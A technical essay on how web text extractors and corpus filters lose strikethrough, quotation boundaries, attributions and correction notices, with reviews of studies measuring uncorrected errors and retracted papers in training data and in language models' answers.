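The rows for paragraphs assume that `del` is on the list of known tags, and the whole table assumes that trafilatura's own extractor produced the final text. If another extractor's output is chosen in step 5, the outcome may differ, because the other extractors start from a copy of the page made before the conversion.

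#### Dropping the words on purpose

A user can also choose the second outcome. Trafilatura's *Settings and customization* describes two lists that control the cleaning in step 2. Trafilatura removes elements on the first list along with their contents, and removes only the tags of elements on the second. Adding `del`, `s` and `strike` to the first list should remove struck-out words. All three names are needed because cleaning comes before conversion. Very short pages could be an exception, since the fallback uses the original page.

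The treatment of `ins` matters just as much. html_cleaning, a separate Rust library, has a preset in *presets.rs* meant to match the cleaning in rs-trafilatura. The preset puts `ins` on both the list of tags to strip and the list of elements to remove, and leaves `del`, `s` and `strike` off both. If the program strips tags first, the inserted words survive. If it removes elements first, the sentence about Florida becomes "The news networks declared Al Gore the winner in Florida." This is worse than any of the three outcomes, because it keeps the withdrawn name and loses the correction. The preset is only indirect evidence about the original Python program, but it shows that an extractor's handling of `del` can't be judged separately from its handling of `ins`.

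### Other routes to plain text

Resiliparse, the extractor used for DCLM and the web part of Dolma 3, returns visible text, so it should keep struck-out words, which are still visible. Its `preserve_formatting` setting is on by default, but it covers paragraphs, lists and other blocks, and the documentation lists no option for marking strikethrough. The likely result is therefore "Friday Saturday" here too.

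Resiliparse users can easily drop struck-out words with the `skip_elements` parameter, which takes CSS selectors, the patterns that stylesheets use to pick out parts of a page. They could list `del`, `s` and `strike`, or add `[style*="line-through"]` to catch lines drawn by a style attribute. For a single website, they could also name the class that its designers use for struck-out text. That wouldn't work for a crawl of millions of sites, where a class named "old" might mark a withdrawn claim on one site and an archive menu on another.

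jusText, used for Nemotron-CC, judges whole blocks of text by features such as length and link density, which don't depend on strikethrough. If jusText keeps a paragraph, it should therefore keep the struck-out words in it as bare text. When an author has struck out an entire block, the outcome probably depends on its length. A long withdrawn paragraph looks like good content, while a short line with an old price may look like boilerplate.

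Common Crawl's WET files have no `del` tags, which mark deleted text in HTML. The converter could in principle have dropped the struck-out words or added a typed mark, but a program that simply copies a page's text would keep the words and lose the strikethrough. Recovering it in a corpus built from WET files, such as C4, requires the raw pages.

Document converters tend to account for strikethrough more than tools that extract the main content of web pages do. The Python converter html2text has a setting for hiding it. Its developers evidently considered all three elements, since *decript_tage.html*, a test file from Debian's package, consists of the word "something" inside `del`, `strike` and `s`.

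Lynx, the text-only browser that Nvidia used for its mathematics and code corpora, traditionally writes a deletion between labels, as in `[DEL: Friday :DEL]`. A reader who doesn't know Markdown can understand these labels more easily than tildes. But in Nvidia's pipelines a language model then rewrites the page, and it might keep the labels, remove them as clutter, or delete the words between them. In a mathematical derivation, a strikethrough can also show that two terms cancel rather than that the author has withdrawn them.

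### Prices, to-do lists, jokes and bills

Keeping the mark is the best outcome, or ties for best, in every case below. The cases differ in how much harm the other two outcomes do.

The drinks advertisement is still clear without its strikethrough, because the seller labels the old price "Recommended retail price" and introduces the new one with "Now selling for just". Many shops write only the two numbers, and without the strikethrough "$3.99 $2.99" might be a discount, a price increase or the prices of two sizes. Deleting the old price is nearly as good as keeping the strikethrough, because it leaves the price a shopper would pay and loses only the fact that the sale takes about a quarter off.

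Losing a strikethrough can be harmless if the wording also shows that the text was withdrawn. Textile's help page has another example, a restaurant notice that strikes out "Today's Special: Salmon" and adds "NO LONGER AVAILABLE". If an extractor drops the strikethrough, readers can still tell from the added words that the salmon is unavailable.

A line through an item on a to-do list means that the task is done, not that the text was false. WHATWG illustrates `del` with a list of four tasks, on which the owner has crossed off "Watch Walter Lewin's lectures" and "Download more tracks". The `datetime` attributes record when. Without the markup, all four tasks look unfinished. Dropping the struck-out items leaves a correct list of remaining tasks, but anyone who wants to know whether the owner watched the lectures needs the mark, and preferably the date.

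The same problem can have more serious consequences at work. Another of WHATWG's examples is a numbered list of four "Stop-ship bugs", faults that must be fixed before a product goes on sale. The second and fourth are struck out, so a reader of the bare text would think that four bugs were holding up the product when only two are. Dropping the struck-out entries fixes the count but can renumber the rest. "Water heater doesn't use renewable fuels" is item 3 in the browser and could become item 2 in the extracted text, so an email that refers to "item 3" would no longer match. Bug numbers such as "Bug 230" would stay the same because they are typed into the text.

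Neither `<del>` nor `<s>` exactly fits the blogger's pretend withdrawal, "my ~~tyrannical~~ patient editor". Most readers won't care which tag produced the line, but they need to see it to get the joke. Dropping the struck-out word leaves a polite sentence that the blogger would probably accept. Keeping the word without the line is clearly the worst of the three options here, because the insult no longer reads as a joke.

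A program can't safely treat all struck-out text the same way, even if it detects every instance. Deleting the text can remove a joke, as with the word "tyrannical", or the record that a task was finished. The HTML tags don't reliably distinguish these cases, because authors and editing software often use `del` or `s` only to make text look crossed out.

**Bills.** Many American state legislatures publish a bill as a marked-up copy of the existing law. A line goes through the words that the bill would repeal, and an underline goes beneath the words it would add. Take an invented bill to open footbridges to cyclists:

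> A person may ~~not~~ ride a bicycle across a public footbridge.

As bare text, this becomes "A person may not ride a bicycle across a public footbridge," which is the opposite of what the bill would enact. Because the sentence is grammatical and shows no sign of missing information, a filter for garbled text would not remove it, and a person checking the corpus would have no reason to go back to the original page.

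Dropping "not" gives the law the sponsors want, which may not be the current law. Until the bill passes and takes effect, cyclists still have to get off and walk. If the bill fails, the text that keeps "not" will still be right about the law, although it is wrong about the bill. If the bill passes, the version without "not" becomes right about both. The page may look the same either way, so no rule for handling the strikethrough can determine the law from that page alone. Wrongly keeping "not" and wrongly dropping it are also hard to tell apart afterwards, since each leaves a complete sentence.

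Additions cause the reverse problem. Suppose that cyclists may now use the footbridges and a second bill would stop them by inserting "not". An extractor that loses the underline would present the proposed ban as current law. Removing struck-out words would not prevent this, because the bill contains none. If a bill repeals an entire section, removing the struck-out words might leave hardly any text to show what the legislature was voting on.

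For bills, therefore, an extractor needs to keep both marks, and a reader needs to know that the document is a proposal. Some legislatures also put deleted words in brackets. An extractor that ignores tags and styles would still copy the brackets, since they are ordinary characters. "A person may [not] ride a bicycle across a public footbridge" is harder to misread than the same sentence without brackets, though a reader who doesn't know the convention could think an editor had inserted the word, as brackets usually indicate in a quotation.

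## Quotation boundaries

Typed quotation marks survive extraction, as do the typed brackets in a bill. But web authors can also set off someone else's words with formatting alone, and the extractors behind the large corpora mostly lose that formatting. An extractor can lose a quotation's boundary (where it starts and stops), its attribution (who said it), or both.

### Four ways to mark a quotation

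The simplest way to mark a quotation is to type the quotation marks. WHATWG considers this just as correct as using `q`, HTML's element for short quotations. But writers also put quotation marks around sarcastic phrases and around words they are discussing as words, such as "ineffable" in one of WHATWG's examples.

The rules for `q` are stricter. Its contents must come from another source, and authors may not use it for sarcasm. They also may not type quotation marks around or inside it, because the browser inserts them. A program that copies only the characters in the HTML therefore gets no quotation marks. The plain-text function in Docs.rs' *crw-extract 0.7.1*, part of a web scraper, works this way. It joins the page's text and collapses the spaces.

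This complaint predates large language models. In *Re*, a message to a W3C mailing list, Van Kesteren (2004) quotes an earlier poster who objected that browsers without support for the HTML `q` element omitted "the potentially vital information that it's a quotation".

In a WHATWG example, a writer quotes an author who quotes a man. Without the quotation marks, the passage ends: "just take longer. I disagreed with him. Well, I disagree even more!" The author disagreed with the man, and the writer disagrees with the author. In the bare text, both disagreements seem to be the writer's.

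HTML marks longer quoted passages with `blockquote`. W3C's *HTML* (2012) describes its typical appearance as a block with a 40-pixel margin on each side and no quotation marks, which is why the Mill Lane page needs its two style rules.

An author can make a passage look like a block quotation by indenting an ordinary paragraph with CSS, but then no tag marks it as a quotation. QUAIL's accessibility test page *If long quotes are in the document, use the “blockquote” element* warns that automated tests can't determine whether text is a quotation.

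The `blockquote` tag can also mislead. In CSS IRL's *I've Been Doing Blockquotes Wrong*, a web developer admits using it for pull quotes, which repeat a striking line from the article. An extractor that marked such a line as a quotation would make the writer's own claim look like someone else's. Length doesn't reliably identify block quotations either. Heydon Works' *The blockquote element* notes that the Chicago Manual of Style recommends them for passages of more than 100 words, while one of the HTML standard's examples is a single short sentence about a narwhal.

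### The contractor's statement in different tools

Trafilatura turns a block quotation into an internal element called `quote`. The function that later writes the text has rules for headings, bold type, strikethrough, links and code. For `quote`, Trafilatura's code only adds line breaks, and it does so whether the formatting option is on or off. Inside a list or table cell, the quotation may not get even those. Going by the code, this part of the sample page comes out as follows:

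```text
Harrow Works, the contractor that maintains the bridge, issued a statement.
Every beam passed inspection in February. Floodwater loosened the bolts.
The council has no record of an inspection since 2024, and the river has not flooded this winter.
```

The start of the quotation is easy to guess because the top line introduces a statement. The end is harder to find. Here the reader can infer it from the meaning, since a contractor would hardly undermine its own defense by mentioning the missing record. If the next paragraph had been "Engineers will test the remaining bolts this week," either the contractor or the newspaper could have said it.

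Trafilatura's documentation lists quotes among the structure that the program extracts. This is true of its XML output, which keeps a `quote` tag, but even there the program removes the tag's attributes, including any web address the author gave for the source.

In the June code, Trafilatura treats a quotation as computer code if its element has a `lang` attribute, which authors use to mark a passage's language. A French quotation in an English article could therefore end up between backticks when formatting is on.

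Resiliparse probably produces the same three lines, since its documentation lists no option for marking quotations.

html2text, the Python converter, keeps both kinds of boundary. Its code puts an angle bracket in front of a block quotation, which is how Markdown marks one:

```text
> Every beam passed inspection in February. Floodwater loosened the bolts.
```

html2text writes a straight double quotation mark at each end of a `q` element. According to Debian's *usage.md*, users can choose other characters with the `OPEN_QUOTE` and `CLOSE_QUOTE` settings. The code tracks only whether a quotation is open, not how many are, so it reverses the marks around a nested quotation. The error doesn't show with straight marks, which are identical, but a user who had chosen French guillemets would get »…« around the inner quotation instead of «…».

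The Markdown converter in Docs.rs' *h2m 0.6.0* also puts an angle bracket before every line of a block quotation. Dataset builders who use such converters still have to keep these brackets through later cleaning. Meta's rule for Llama 3, which removed Markdown markers, would presumably have deleted them.

### When the words stay and the name goes

WHATWG's *Grouping content* requires any attribution to go outside the `blockquote`. The speaker's name is therefore in a different element from the quoted words, so an extractor may keep one and discard the other.

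The trafilatura preset of html_cleaning, in Docs.rs' *html-cleaning 0.3.0*, again gives indirect evidence of what happens.

| Where the page names the speaker | Likely result |
|---|---|
| In the sentence before the quotation | The name stays |
| In a `cite` element within a sentence | The preset removes the tag and keeps the name |
| In a `footer` below the quotation | The preset removes the name and keeps the quotation |
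| In the caption of a `figure` that holds the quotation | The preset removes both |
| On a line of its own after the quotation | The extractor keeps the name, but a later filter may delete it |

The HTML standard reserves the `cite` element for titles of works, which makes it a poor place for a person's name. A name placed there nevertheless survives text extraction because it is part of the running text. A caption is a more orthodox choice, and WHATWG uses one to credit a passage to the astronomer Carl Sagan. A program that removed only the caption would make Sagan's words appear to be someone else's, while removing the passage as well would lose information without misattributing it.

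Authors can also give the source's web address in a `cite` attribute on the `blockquote` tag. Readers don't normally see it, but a converter can keep it. The Ruby tool Coradoc, documented in RubyDoc.info's *Class*, copies the address into its output.

The table's last row depends on what happens after extraction. One of WHATWG's examples is a quotation that begins "I contend that we are both atheists", followed by a separate paragraph containing a dash and the name Stephen Roberts. C4's punctuation rule would keep the quotation, because it ends in a full stop, and delete the name. If a church had quoted Roberts to answer his argument, the quotation would then appear to be the church's own statement.

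NVIDIA's data toolkit could produce the same result in a different way. *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* lists a setting called `required_stopword_density`, with a default of 0.32. If the toolkit applies this threshold to each paragraph, as seems likely, about a third of the words must be stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "that". Roberts's argument would easily pass, but the line with the name would fail because it contains no stop words.

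These three studies don't establish how often this happens in a real corpus. Neither the benchmark comparison by Penedo and colleagues nor Freeburg's markup count gives an error rate for attribution in extracted text, and the attribution drift that Hagar and colleagues observed didn't come from extraction.

A direct measurement would be fairly simple. One group of people would read a sample of pages in a browser and note who says each quoted sentence, and another group would do the same from the extracted text. The two groups would sometimes disagree even if the extractor were perfect, so a third group would also need to read the pages in a browser to show how often readers of the same version disagree.

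### Replies that repeat earlier messages

In forums and email, people often copy the message they are answering, as in WHATWG's narwhal example. A user called t3yw posts, "I bet a narwhal would love that." Another, greg, quotes the line and objects that narwhals don't eat bacon. t3yw then quotes both remarks and mocks the objection, and a third user, fred, quotes the original bet to make his own joke.

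Only t3yw wrote "I bet a narwhal would love that", and only once, but the sentence appears four times in the page's source. If an extractor drops the quotation boundaries, greg seems to make the bet and immediately contradict it. t3yw's second post would then include the text "I bet a narwhal would love that. Dude narwhals don't eat bacon." Anyone counting the people on the page who endorse the claim would include greg, the one person who rejected it.

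The second post has one quotation inside another, and the nesting shows who said what. Trafilatura removes nested `quote` tags, so even its XML output puts t3yw's bet and greg's objection in a single quotation. html2text marks greg's words with one angle bracket and t3yw's older words with two, which preserves the order of the conversation.

The usernames are in a `header` element above each post. html_cleaning's trafilatura preset keeps `header`, but the library's more aggressive preset removes it. A corpus built with the more aggressive preset would have the posts without the names, so a reader couldn't tell that t3yw wrote two of them.

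Email archives mark quotations less consistently. Debian's *HTML::Quoted*, the manual page for a Perl module that finds quoted text in messages, says that some mail programs use `blockquote` while others put an angle bracket at the start of each paragraph, and that HTML replies to plain-text threads are messier. The brackets are more likely than the `blockquote` tags to survive extraction. With formatting on, however, trafilatura puts a backslash before an angle bracket at the start of a paragraph so that Markdown software won't treat the paragraph as a quotation.

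In van Kesteren's message, each line of the earlier poster's proposal begins with one of these brackets, and below it van Kesteren writes, "That sounds like a great idea." If a program removed the brackets, van Kesteren would seem to have written both the proposal and the praise for it.

### Wikipedia templates

Wikipedia's editors write in wikitext, a markup language in which double curly brackets call up a template. Some templates produce block quotations, and others produce the tags that editors attach to claims they doubt. Suppose Wikipedia had an article on the footbridge:

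```text
The contractor blamed the weather:
{{Blockquote|text=Floodwater loosened the bolts.|author=Harrow Works}}
The council rejected this. The bridge opened in 1911.{{Disputed inline|date=March 2026}}
```

mwparserfromhell, a Python library for processing wikitext, drops templates by default when a user asks it to strip the markup:

```text
The contractor blamed the weather:

The council rejected this. The bridge opened in 1911.
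```

The quotation has disappeared, so nobody will mistake it for Wikipedia's own claim, but readers can no longer tell what the council rejected. Losing the dispute tag is worse, because the sentence about 1911 is still there and now reads like any other statement in the encyclopedia.

The library can also keep the values inside templates. This restores the contractor's sentence, followed by the words "Harrow Works" with nothing to connect them. The dispute tag would leave only its date, "March 2026", at the end of the disputed sentence.

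WikiExtractor, another common tool, can expand templates into the text they would display. Some newer corpora, such as Hugging Face's FineWiki, released in 2025, start instead from pages that Wikipedia's software has already turned into HTML. In rendered pages, the quotation is an ordinary `blockquote` and the dispute tag is a short bracketed note, so neither is lost before extraction. The extractor can still lose both if it treats the quotation as trafilatura treats the contractor's statement and removes the bracketed note as clutter.

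### A fact-check, a review and an interview

Fact-checkers have to repeat false claims to refute them. Imagine that the Mill Lane newspaper investigates a rumor and puts the rumor in a block quotation, with the verdict "False" in an image beside it. Trafilatura's text might look like this:

```text
A post about the footbridge makes this claim:
Engineers warned the council in January that the bolts were loose.
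The council buried their report to save money.
The council has shown us all its letters from the engineers. None of them mentions the bolts.
```

The verdict is missing because trafilatura leaves out images by default. The opening line still attributes the claim to a post, and the last line contradicts at least part of it, so a careful reader can work out what happened. But the sentence about burying the report could be mistaken for the newspaper's own finding.

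Under C4's rule, the filter deletes the opening line because it ends in a colon. The passage then begins with two flat accusations against the council, followed by a sentence that seems to conflict with them. The deleted line contained the only words that showed who made the accusations, and the filter would delete any other line that introduces a quotation and ends in a colon.

Long quotations are riskier because dataset builders usually cut or pack documents into sequences of a fixed length before training. If the cut falls in the middle of a quoted post, the rest of the post reaches the model without the introduction, even if the extractor and the filters kept it. Typed quotation marks don't fully solve this, since the opening mark is on the other side of the cut. An angle bracket on every line would still mark the remaining text as quoted.

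Losing the quotation markup in a review can make it unclear whom "I" refers to. Suppose a reviewer quotes an engineer's memoir in a `blockquote`: "I have built forty footbridges. Yearly inspections are a waste of money." The reviewer then writes, "I have inspected footbridges for twenty years, and this advice will get someone killed." In bare text, one person appears to have both careers and hold both opinions. The contradiction is at least a sign that a boundary is missing.

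If the reviewer had rebutted the engineer a page earlier and moved on to the book's photographs, there would be no such warning, and "Yearly inspections are a waste of money" would read as the reviewer's opinion. Edits within a quotation sometimes help identify it, as in WHATWG's example of a shortened quotation, "[Jane] then said she liked [...] fish." Writers rarely use brackets like these in their own sentences, so they suggest a quotation even when the extractor has removed the markup showing where it starts and ends.

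Interviews rarely use quotation elements, and WHATWG says `blockquote` is not appropriate for conversations. Many publications instead type the speaker's name or initials before each answer. These labels survive extraction if they share a line with the answer, but labels on their own lines can be removed by the same filters as Stephen Roberts's name.

Other publications print the questions in bold and the answers in ordinary type, without names. Trafilatura's formatting option would help because it puts asterisks around bold text. With the option off, question marks usually show where the interviewer is speaking, but they don't help when the interviewer makes a statement. If the newspaper's reporter says, "You cut the inspection budget in 2024," and the head of the council replies, "We had no choice after the flood," the bare text is two consecutive sentences, and only the change from "you"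 to "we" suggests that they come from different people.

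## Correction and retraction notices

Unlike the contractor's statement, "Three people were hurt" is the Mill Lane newspaper's own claim, which it retracted in a box beside the story. If extraction drops a notice like this, the harm depends on whether and how the publisher changed the original text.

### Where publishers put their corrections

Many newsrooms fix the story and add a notice about the old error. In its published standards, the Associated Press tells editors to overwrite a live online story and add a note, labeled as a correction, that points out both the error and the fix. If the Mill Lane newspaper had done this, its story would read "Nobody was hurt", with a note underneath: "An earlier version of this story reported three injuries." If an extractor drops that note, the story is still right, though readers who remember the three injuries won't find an explanation.

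Losing half of such a note can be worse than losing all of it. Suppose the newspaper had quoted its old text on a separate line:

```text
Correction: An earlier version of this story contained the following sentence:
Three people were hurt when the beam fell.
```

C4's punctuation rule would delete the upper line because it ends in a colon, and keep the lower one. The story would then contain both "Nobody was hurt" and, a few lines later, the claim its editors had removed.

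On the actual sample page, only the box contradicts the false sentence, so even a careful reader couldn't detect the error without it.

Other publishers leave the original alone and issue the correction as a separate document. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, describes two examples. The European Union corrects its laws through corrigenda in its Official Journal, and also offers consolidated versions that include the corrections. The RFC Editor, which publishes the technical documents behind the internet, keeps a list of errata and marks some of them "Verified". Even a perfect extractor would get the uncorrected text from the original page, because that page never had a correction notice.

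The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many publishers follow, advises journals to link a retraction notice to every online version of the article, make the notice free to read and give the reason for the retraction. According to *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), some journals replace the article with a notice and keep the article's DOI, its permanent identifier. Others publish the notice as a separate document with its own DOI. *Nature* and the *BMJ* publish separate notices outside their paywalls, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). The same article reports that publishers use different labels, including "erratum", "expression of concern" and "retracted", and that copies of a paper may also be on preprint servers and other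 websites.

Replacing the retracted article protects a training corpus best, at least for pages crawled after the retraction, because the withdrawn text is no longer there to collect. If the notice is published separately, a corpus may contain the article, the notice, both or neither. Even when it contains both, a model has to connect the notice to the article.

### How a notice disappears from the page

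The correction box at Mill Lane is in an `aside` element, which Trafilatura discards by default, according to its documentation. Extraction therefore removes the whole box, including its heading and both sentences. Users can keep it with one line of code that takes `aside` off the list of discarded elements, but this also keeps side boxes unrelated to corrections.

A correction in a `footer` below the story may disappear too, since html_cleaning's trafilatura preset and Resiliparse's main-content setting both drop footers.

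A notice in an ordinary `div` is safer, but it can still be removed. Trafilatura's code first deletes sections that match its patterns for unwanted content, then makes two passes through the remaining `div` elements, lists and paragraphs to remove those with too high a share of links. A notice consisting only of the linked words "Read our correction" could be removed at this stage.

Some programs also score a block by the names its designers gave it. Readability.js, the program behind Firefox's reader view, has a list of names that count against a block. In the copy on Hugging Face, these include "sidebar", "footer", "footnote" and "remark". "Correction" isn't on the lists of good or bad names, so a box with the class "correction" gets no special treatment, while one with the class "correction-footnote" loses points. One of trafilatura's fallbacks is a Python relative of Readability.

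#### Short notices and common words

NVIDIA's version of trafilatura applies the 32% stop-word threshold to each paragraph. Suppose the Mill Lane correction had been an ordinary paragraph that reached this filter:

> Nobody was hurt when the beam fell. We reported three injuries in error.

Counting "was", "when", "the", "we" and "in" as stop words gives 5 out of 13 words, or 38%, so the correction passes. A shorter notice, such as "Correction: no injuries reported Monday", has one stop word out of five words, or 20%, and fails.

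The paragraph with the false claim comes closer to passing the filter. "A steel beam fell from the Mill Lane footbridge on Monday morning. Three people were hurt." has 16 words, of which five ("a", "from", "the", "on" and "were") are stop words. That is 31%, just under the threshold. The paragraph would pass if the list of stop words also included "three". The filter may keep the error, the correction or both, regardless of which is true.

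C4's punctuation rule would remove only the correction's heading, and the correction still makes sense without it. But C4's builders also dropped lines of fewer than five words, so "We regret the error" would be removed even if it ended with a full stop. If a journal marks a retraction only by adding "RETRACTED:" to the article's title, the punctuation rule deletes the title and keeps the article.

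#### Stock wording

Notices that use the same words on many pages look like boilerplate. Trafilatura's optional duplicate removal, which NVIDIA's version turns on, checks passages of at least 100 characters and allows two repetitions. The Mill Lane correction is only 72 characters long, so the program wouldn't check it. A publisher's standard paragraph could easily be longer:

> The editors have retracted this article. Readers should not rely on its findings. The full notice is available on the journal's website.

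If this paragraph appeared on thousands of pages, the filter could remove it from nearly all of them. C4's builders kept only one copy of each repeated three-sentence passage, so this notice would remain on a single page. A notice that names the article and gives the reason is different on every page, so both filters would keep it. The ethics committee's advice to state the reason was meant for human readers, but it also helps keep notices from being filtered out.

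The newspaper's choice of where to put its correction therefore matters a great deal:

| Where the correction is | Likely result |
|---|---|
| In an `aside` beside the story | Trafilatura removes it |
| In a `footer` below the story | html_cleaning's trafilatura preset removes it |
| In a `div` with the class "sidebar" | Readability's name patterns count against it |
| In the headline, as "Corrected:" | C4's punctuation rule deletes the headline |
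| In its own paragraph in the story | It stays if it is a full sentence with enough stop words |
| In the same paragraph as the false sentence | It stays if the false sentence stays |

These filters work on whole elements, paragraphs or lines, so they cannot easily separate a correction from an error in the same paragraph. Newspapers seldom put corrections there, because a paragraph with the error fixed is easier to read.

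### Corrections that were never attached

Gracia measured how often official corrections are missing from four public datasets. The study covers EU law, internet standards and retracted science. Gracia has filed patent applications and has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops knowledge tools for businesses and the measurement instrument used in the study.

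Gracia preregistered every step, writing down the question, data, measures, pass mark and predictions before running it. Gracia also recorded a hash of the files in the Bitcoin blockchain to prove when they existed. For three steps, the blockchain record came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plan came first is in Gracia's own logs. Gracia already knew part of the result when making some predictions, and presents the preregistration as a way to trace the work, not as proof of bold predictions.

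Anthropic's AI model Claude did all the reading and judging in separate sessions, and further Claude sessions checked that work. A lawyer was meant to review it, but ChatGPT and Gemini did so instead and were shown Claude's classifications. A law student confirmed the published legal examples and six model answers. Gracia calls the lack of human review the study's main limitation. The checks could also repeat Claude's mistakes, because Claude did both the judging and the checking.

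Six of the checks failed, two of them on the same step:

| Step | Result of the check | What Gracia did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the legal dataset | 24 of 30 correct | Changed the search rule after reading the cases; the new rule got 30 of 30 on a fresh sample |
| Estimating how often errors circulate on the web | Failed twice | Dropped the estimate and counted confirmed copies |
| Matching retracted papers by title and year | 25 of 30 correct | Kept the rule and measured its accuracy on 150 new cases |
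| Finding later citations inside the science corpus | 19 of 30 correct | Switched to OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers |
| Reading how later papers use retracted ones | 24 of 32 confirmed | Reported the 24 as individual cases |

#### EU law

The legal dataset, EurlexResources, contains EU acts as first published. Gracia searched it for passages that the EU later corrected in a single language version (French, Italian or English). Of the 2,082 corrections the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing, and the dataset still had the erroneous wording. This figure depends on the search rule that Gracia changed after the failed check. It is also not very surprising, because the acts are the original versions and Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents checked.

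Some errors are serious. The French version of a directive on working time in road transport required employers to keep records for at least one year, and a correction changed this to two years. In the Italian version of the EU's database directive, a correction changed "obtaining, verifying and presenting" to "obtaining, verifying or presenting". In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number is 20. Of the 46 errors, 21 were in acts still in force.

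The same errors also appear on ordinary websites. Gracia confirmed that at least 124 of 1,764 erroneous passages had copies in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. A further check reduced the count to about 116. For 113 of the original 124, the confirmed copy was on a site not run by the EU, so correcting the official page would not have changed it.

#### Internet standards

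Gracia searched a sample of FineWeb for 2,321 passages with verified errata and found copies of 60, all in pages crawled more than a month after someone reported the error. One is from a standard that lets a computer begin a connection with a "larger" initial window of data, where the correct word is "smaller". The corrected wording of only two of the 60 also appeared in later pages.

The result depends on which date is used. The number of cases fell from 60 to two when Gracia counted from each erratum's last update instead of its original report. Many errata had a 2019 update date because of a move to a new system, so the stricter count probably excludes real cases.

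#### Retracted science

Gracia took a list of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 from the database of Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, and searched for them in peS2o, the science corpus in Dolma. About 12,200 of them, nearly a third, were there. In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus.

Not all of these 12,200 papers contain false findings. A plagiarized result, for example, can be correct. Retraction notices often give several reasons. They cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the initial matches, paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11%, and duplicate publication for 10%.

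Later papers can repeat a retracted claim without the retraction notice. Of 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 citations whose use Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. This sample is too small, and depends too much on which publishers' sites were accessible, to give a rate.

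Most of the losses Gracia measured occurred because corrigenda and errata were separate documents that nobody had joined to the text before it entered the datasets, not because of HTML extraction. Even an extractor that kept every side box and footer would have produced almost the same EU directives. Gracia recommends adding a metadata field to each document that points to its correction or retraction, using lists that EUR-Lex, the RFC Editor and the publishers' registry Crossref already provide.

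### What models answer about corrected passages

To see what models had learned, Gracia wrote 59 questions based on serious errors in EU law, each with different answers in the published and corrected versions. Three Mistral models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B answered them without documents. The models gave neither version in 57% of their 295 answers and said they didn't know in only one.

When the models committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one in 57 of 127 answers (45%). The uncertainty range is 31% to 60%, allowing for all five models having answered the same questions. The rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the others. It ranged from 37% to 50% across the models, with no visible trend by size. All five models got one food-safety question wrong. Their answers matched the published text, in which a particular test on plastic packaging was not mandatory, but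 the corrected text requires the test.

Choosing at random between the two versions would give 50%, so the 45% doesn't show that the models had memorized the errors. The test also had no comparison questions about passages that never needed correction. A model that is bad at detailed questions about EU law could produce similar results.

Gracia then showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which was correct and applied. They chose the corrected version 53.4% of the time. Giving them the name of the act made no difference. The four larger models answered "B" in 82% to 95% of cases, whichever version was labeled "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answers "B" would choose the corrected version exactly half the time.

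With labels that gave each version's date and identified the corrigendum, the share rose to 92.9%. The four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time. This was an easy test, since the prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum and the label showed which, but it shows that the larger models could use a correction notice when given one. The models saw the labels only in the prompt, so the test did not measure the effect of adding labels during training.

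#### A null result

Gracia also tried to link the models' preferences to the legal dataset. The test compared two masked language models, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. One had trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources, and the other was the base model it started from. For each version of a passage $x$, the test hides one token at a time and adds up how well the model predicts it:

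$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t}),$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the passage with token $x_t$ hidden. A model "prefers" the version with the higher score.

Gracia predicted that the legal model would prefer the erroneous version at least five percentage points more often than the base model. Over 1,602 pairs, the legal model preferred it slightly less often, 53.0% against 54.6%, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.21$). With a score averaged per token, the legal model preferred the errors 4.1 points less often. The study therefore doesn't trace any model's answers to the datasets it measured, but it doesn't rule out a link for other models, since the two in this test are much smaller than the ones that answered the questions and work differently.

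### Retracted papers from memory

A corrigendum to an EU directive may appear only once in a model's training data, or not at all. Famous retractions are an easier test, because news stories and blogs repeat them.

Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the research quality of 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of these papers and had corrected, replaced or expressed concern about many of the rest. The researchers submitted each paper's title and abstract 30 times through an API without web search. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Most of the papers (73%) averaged between three and four stars on a British scale where three means "internationally excellent" and four means "world leading".

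The researchers also mistakenly submitted two papers whose abstracts had been replaced by retraction notices, and ChatGPT gave them 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The scores may be low because ChatGPT identified the papers as retracted, or because a notice contains no research to rate highly.

The same researchers extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It called the claim true or probably true in 43.8% of answers, consistent with research in 9.5%, and partly or sometimes true in 13.0%. For 12 claims, it gave a positive answer all ten times. One of these claims was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah species. The species was named from a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

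That example is a clear error, but the overall rate is harder to interpret. Other research may support a claim from a retracted paper, and the researchers had no comparison set of claims from papers in good standing. ChatGPT was more cautious about some health claims, including three about COVID-19 that it never endorsed. Developers may have trained it to be careful with these topics, or its training data may have included many articles that disputed the claims.

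Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models with downloadable weights the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, early enough for the news to reach the models' training data. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%).

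All three models agreed on 14 retracted papers, when chance would have produced agreement on about 0.5, so lucky guessing does not explain their correct answers. False alarms were rare. Given titles and abstracts from a set of 34,070 papers in eight journals, the models falsely claimed a retraction 28 times and correctly answered that a paper stood 48,803 times. The models had evidently learned something about retractions, but they often got the details wrong. For a famous paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave "data fabrication" as a reason, which is not among the reasons in the official notice.

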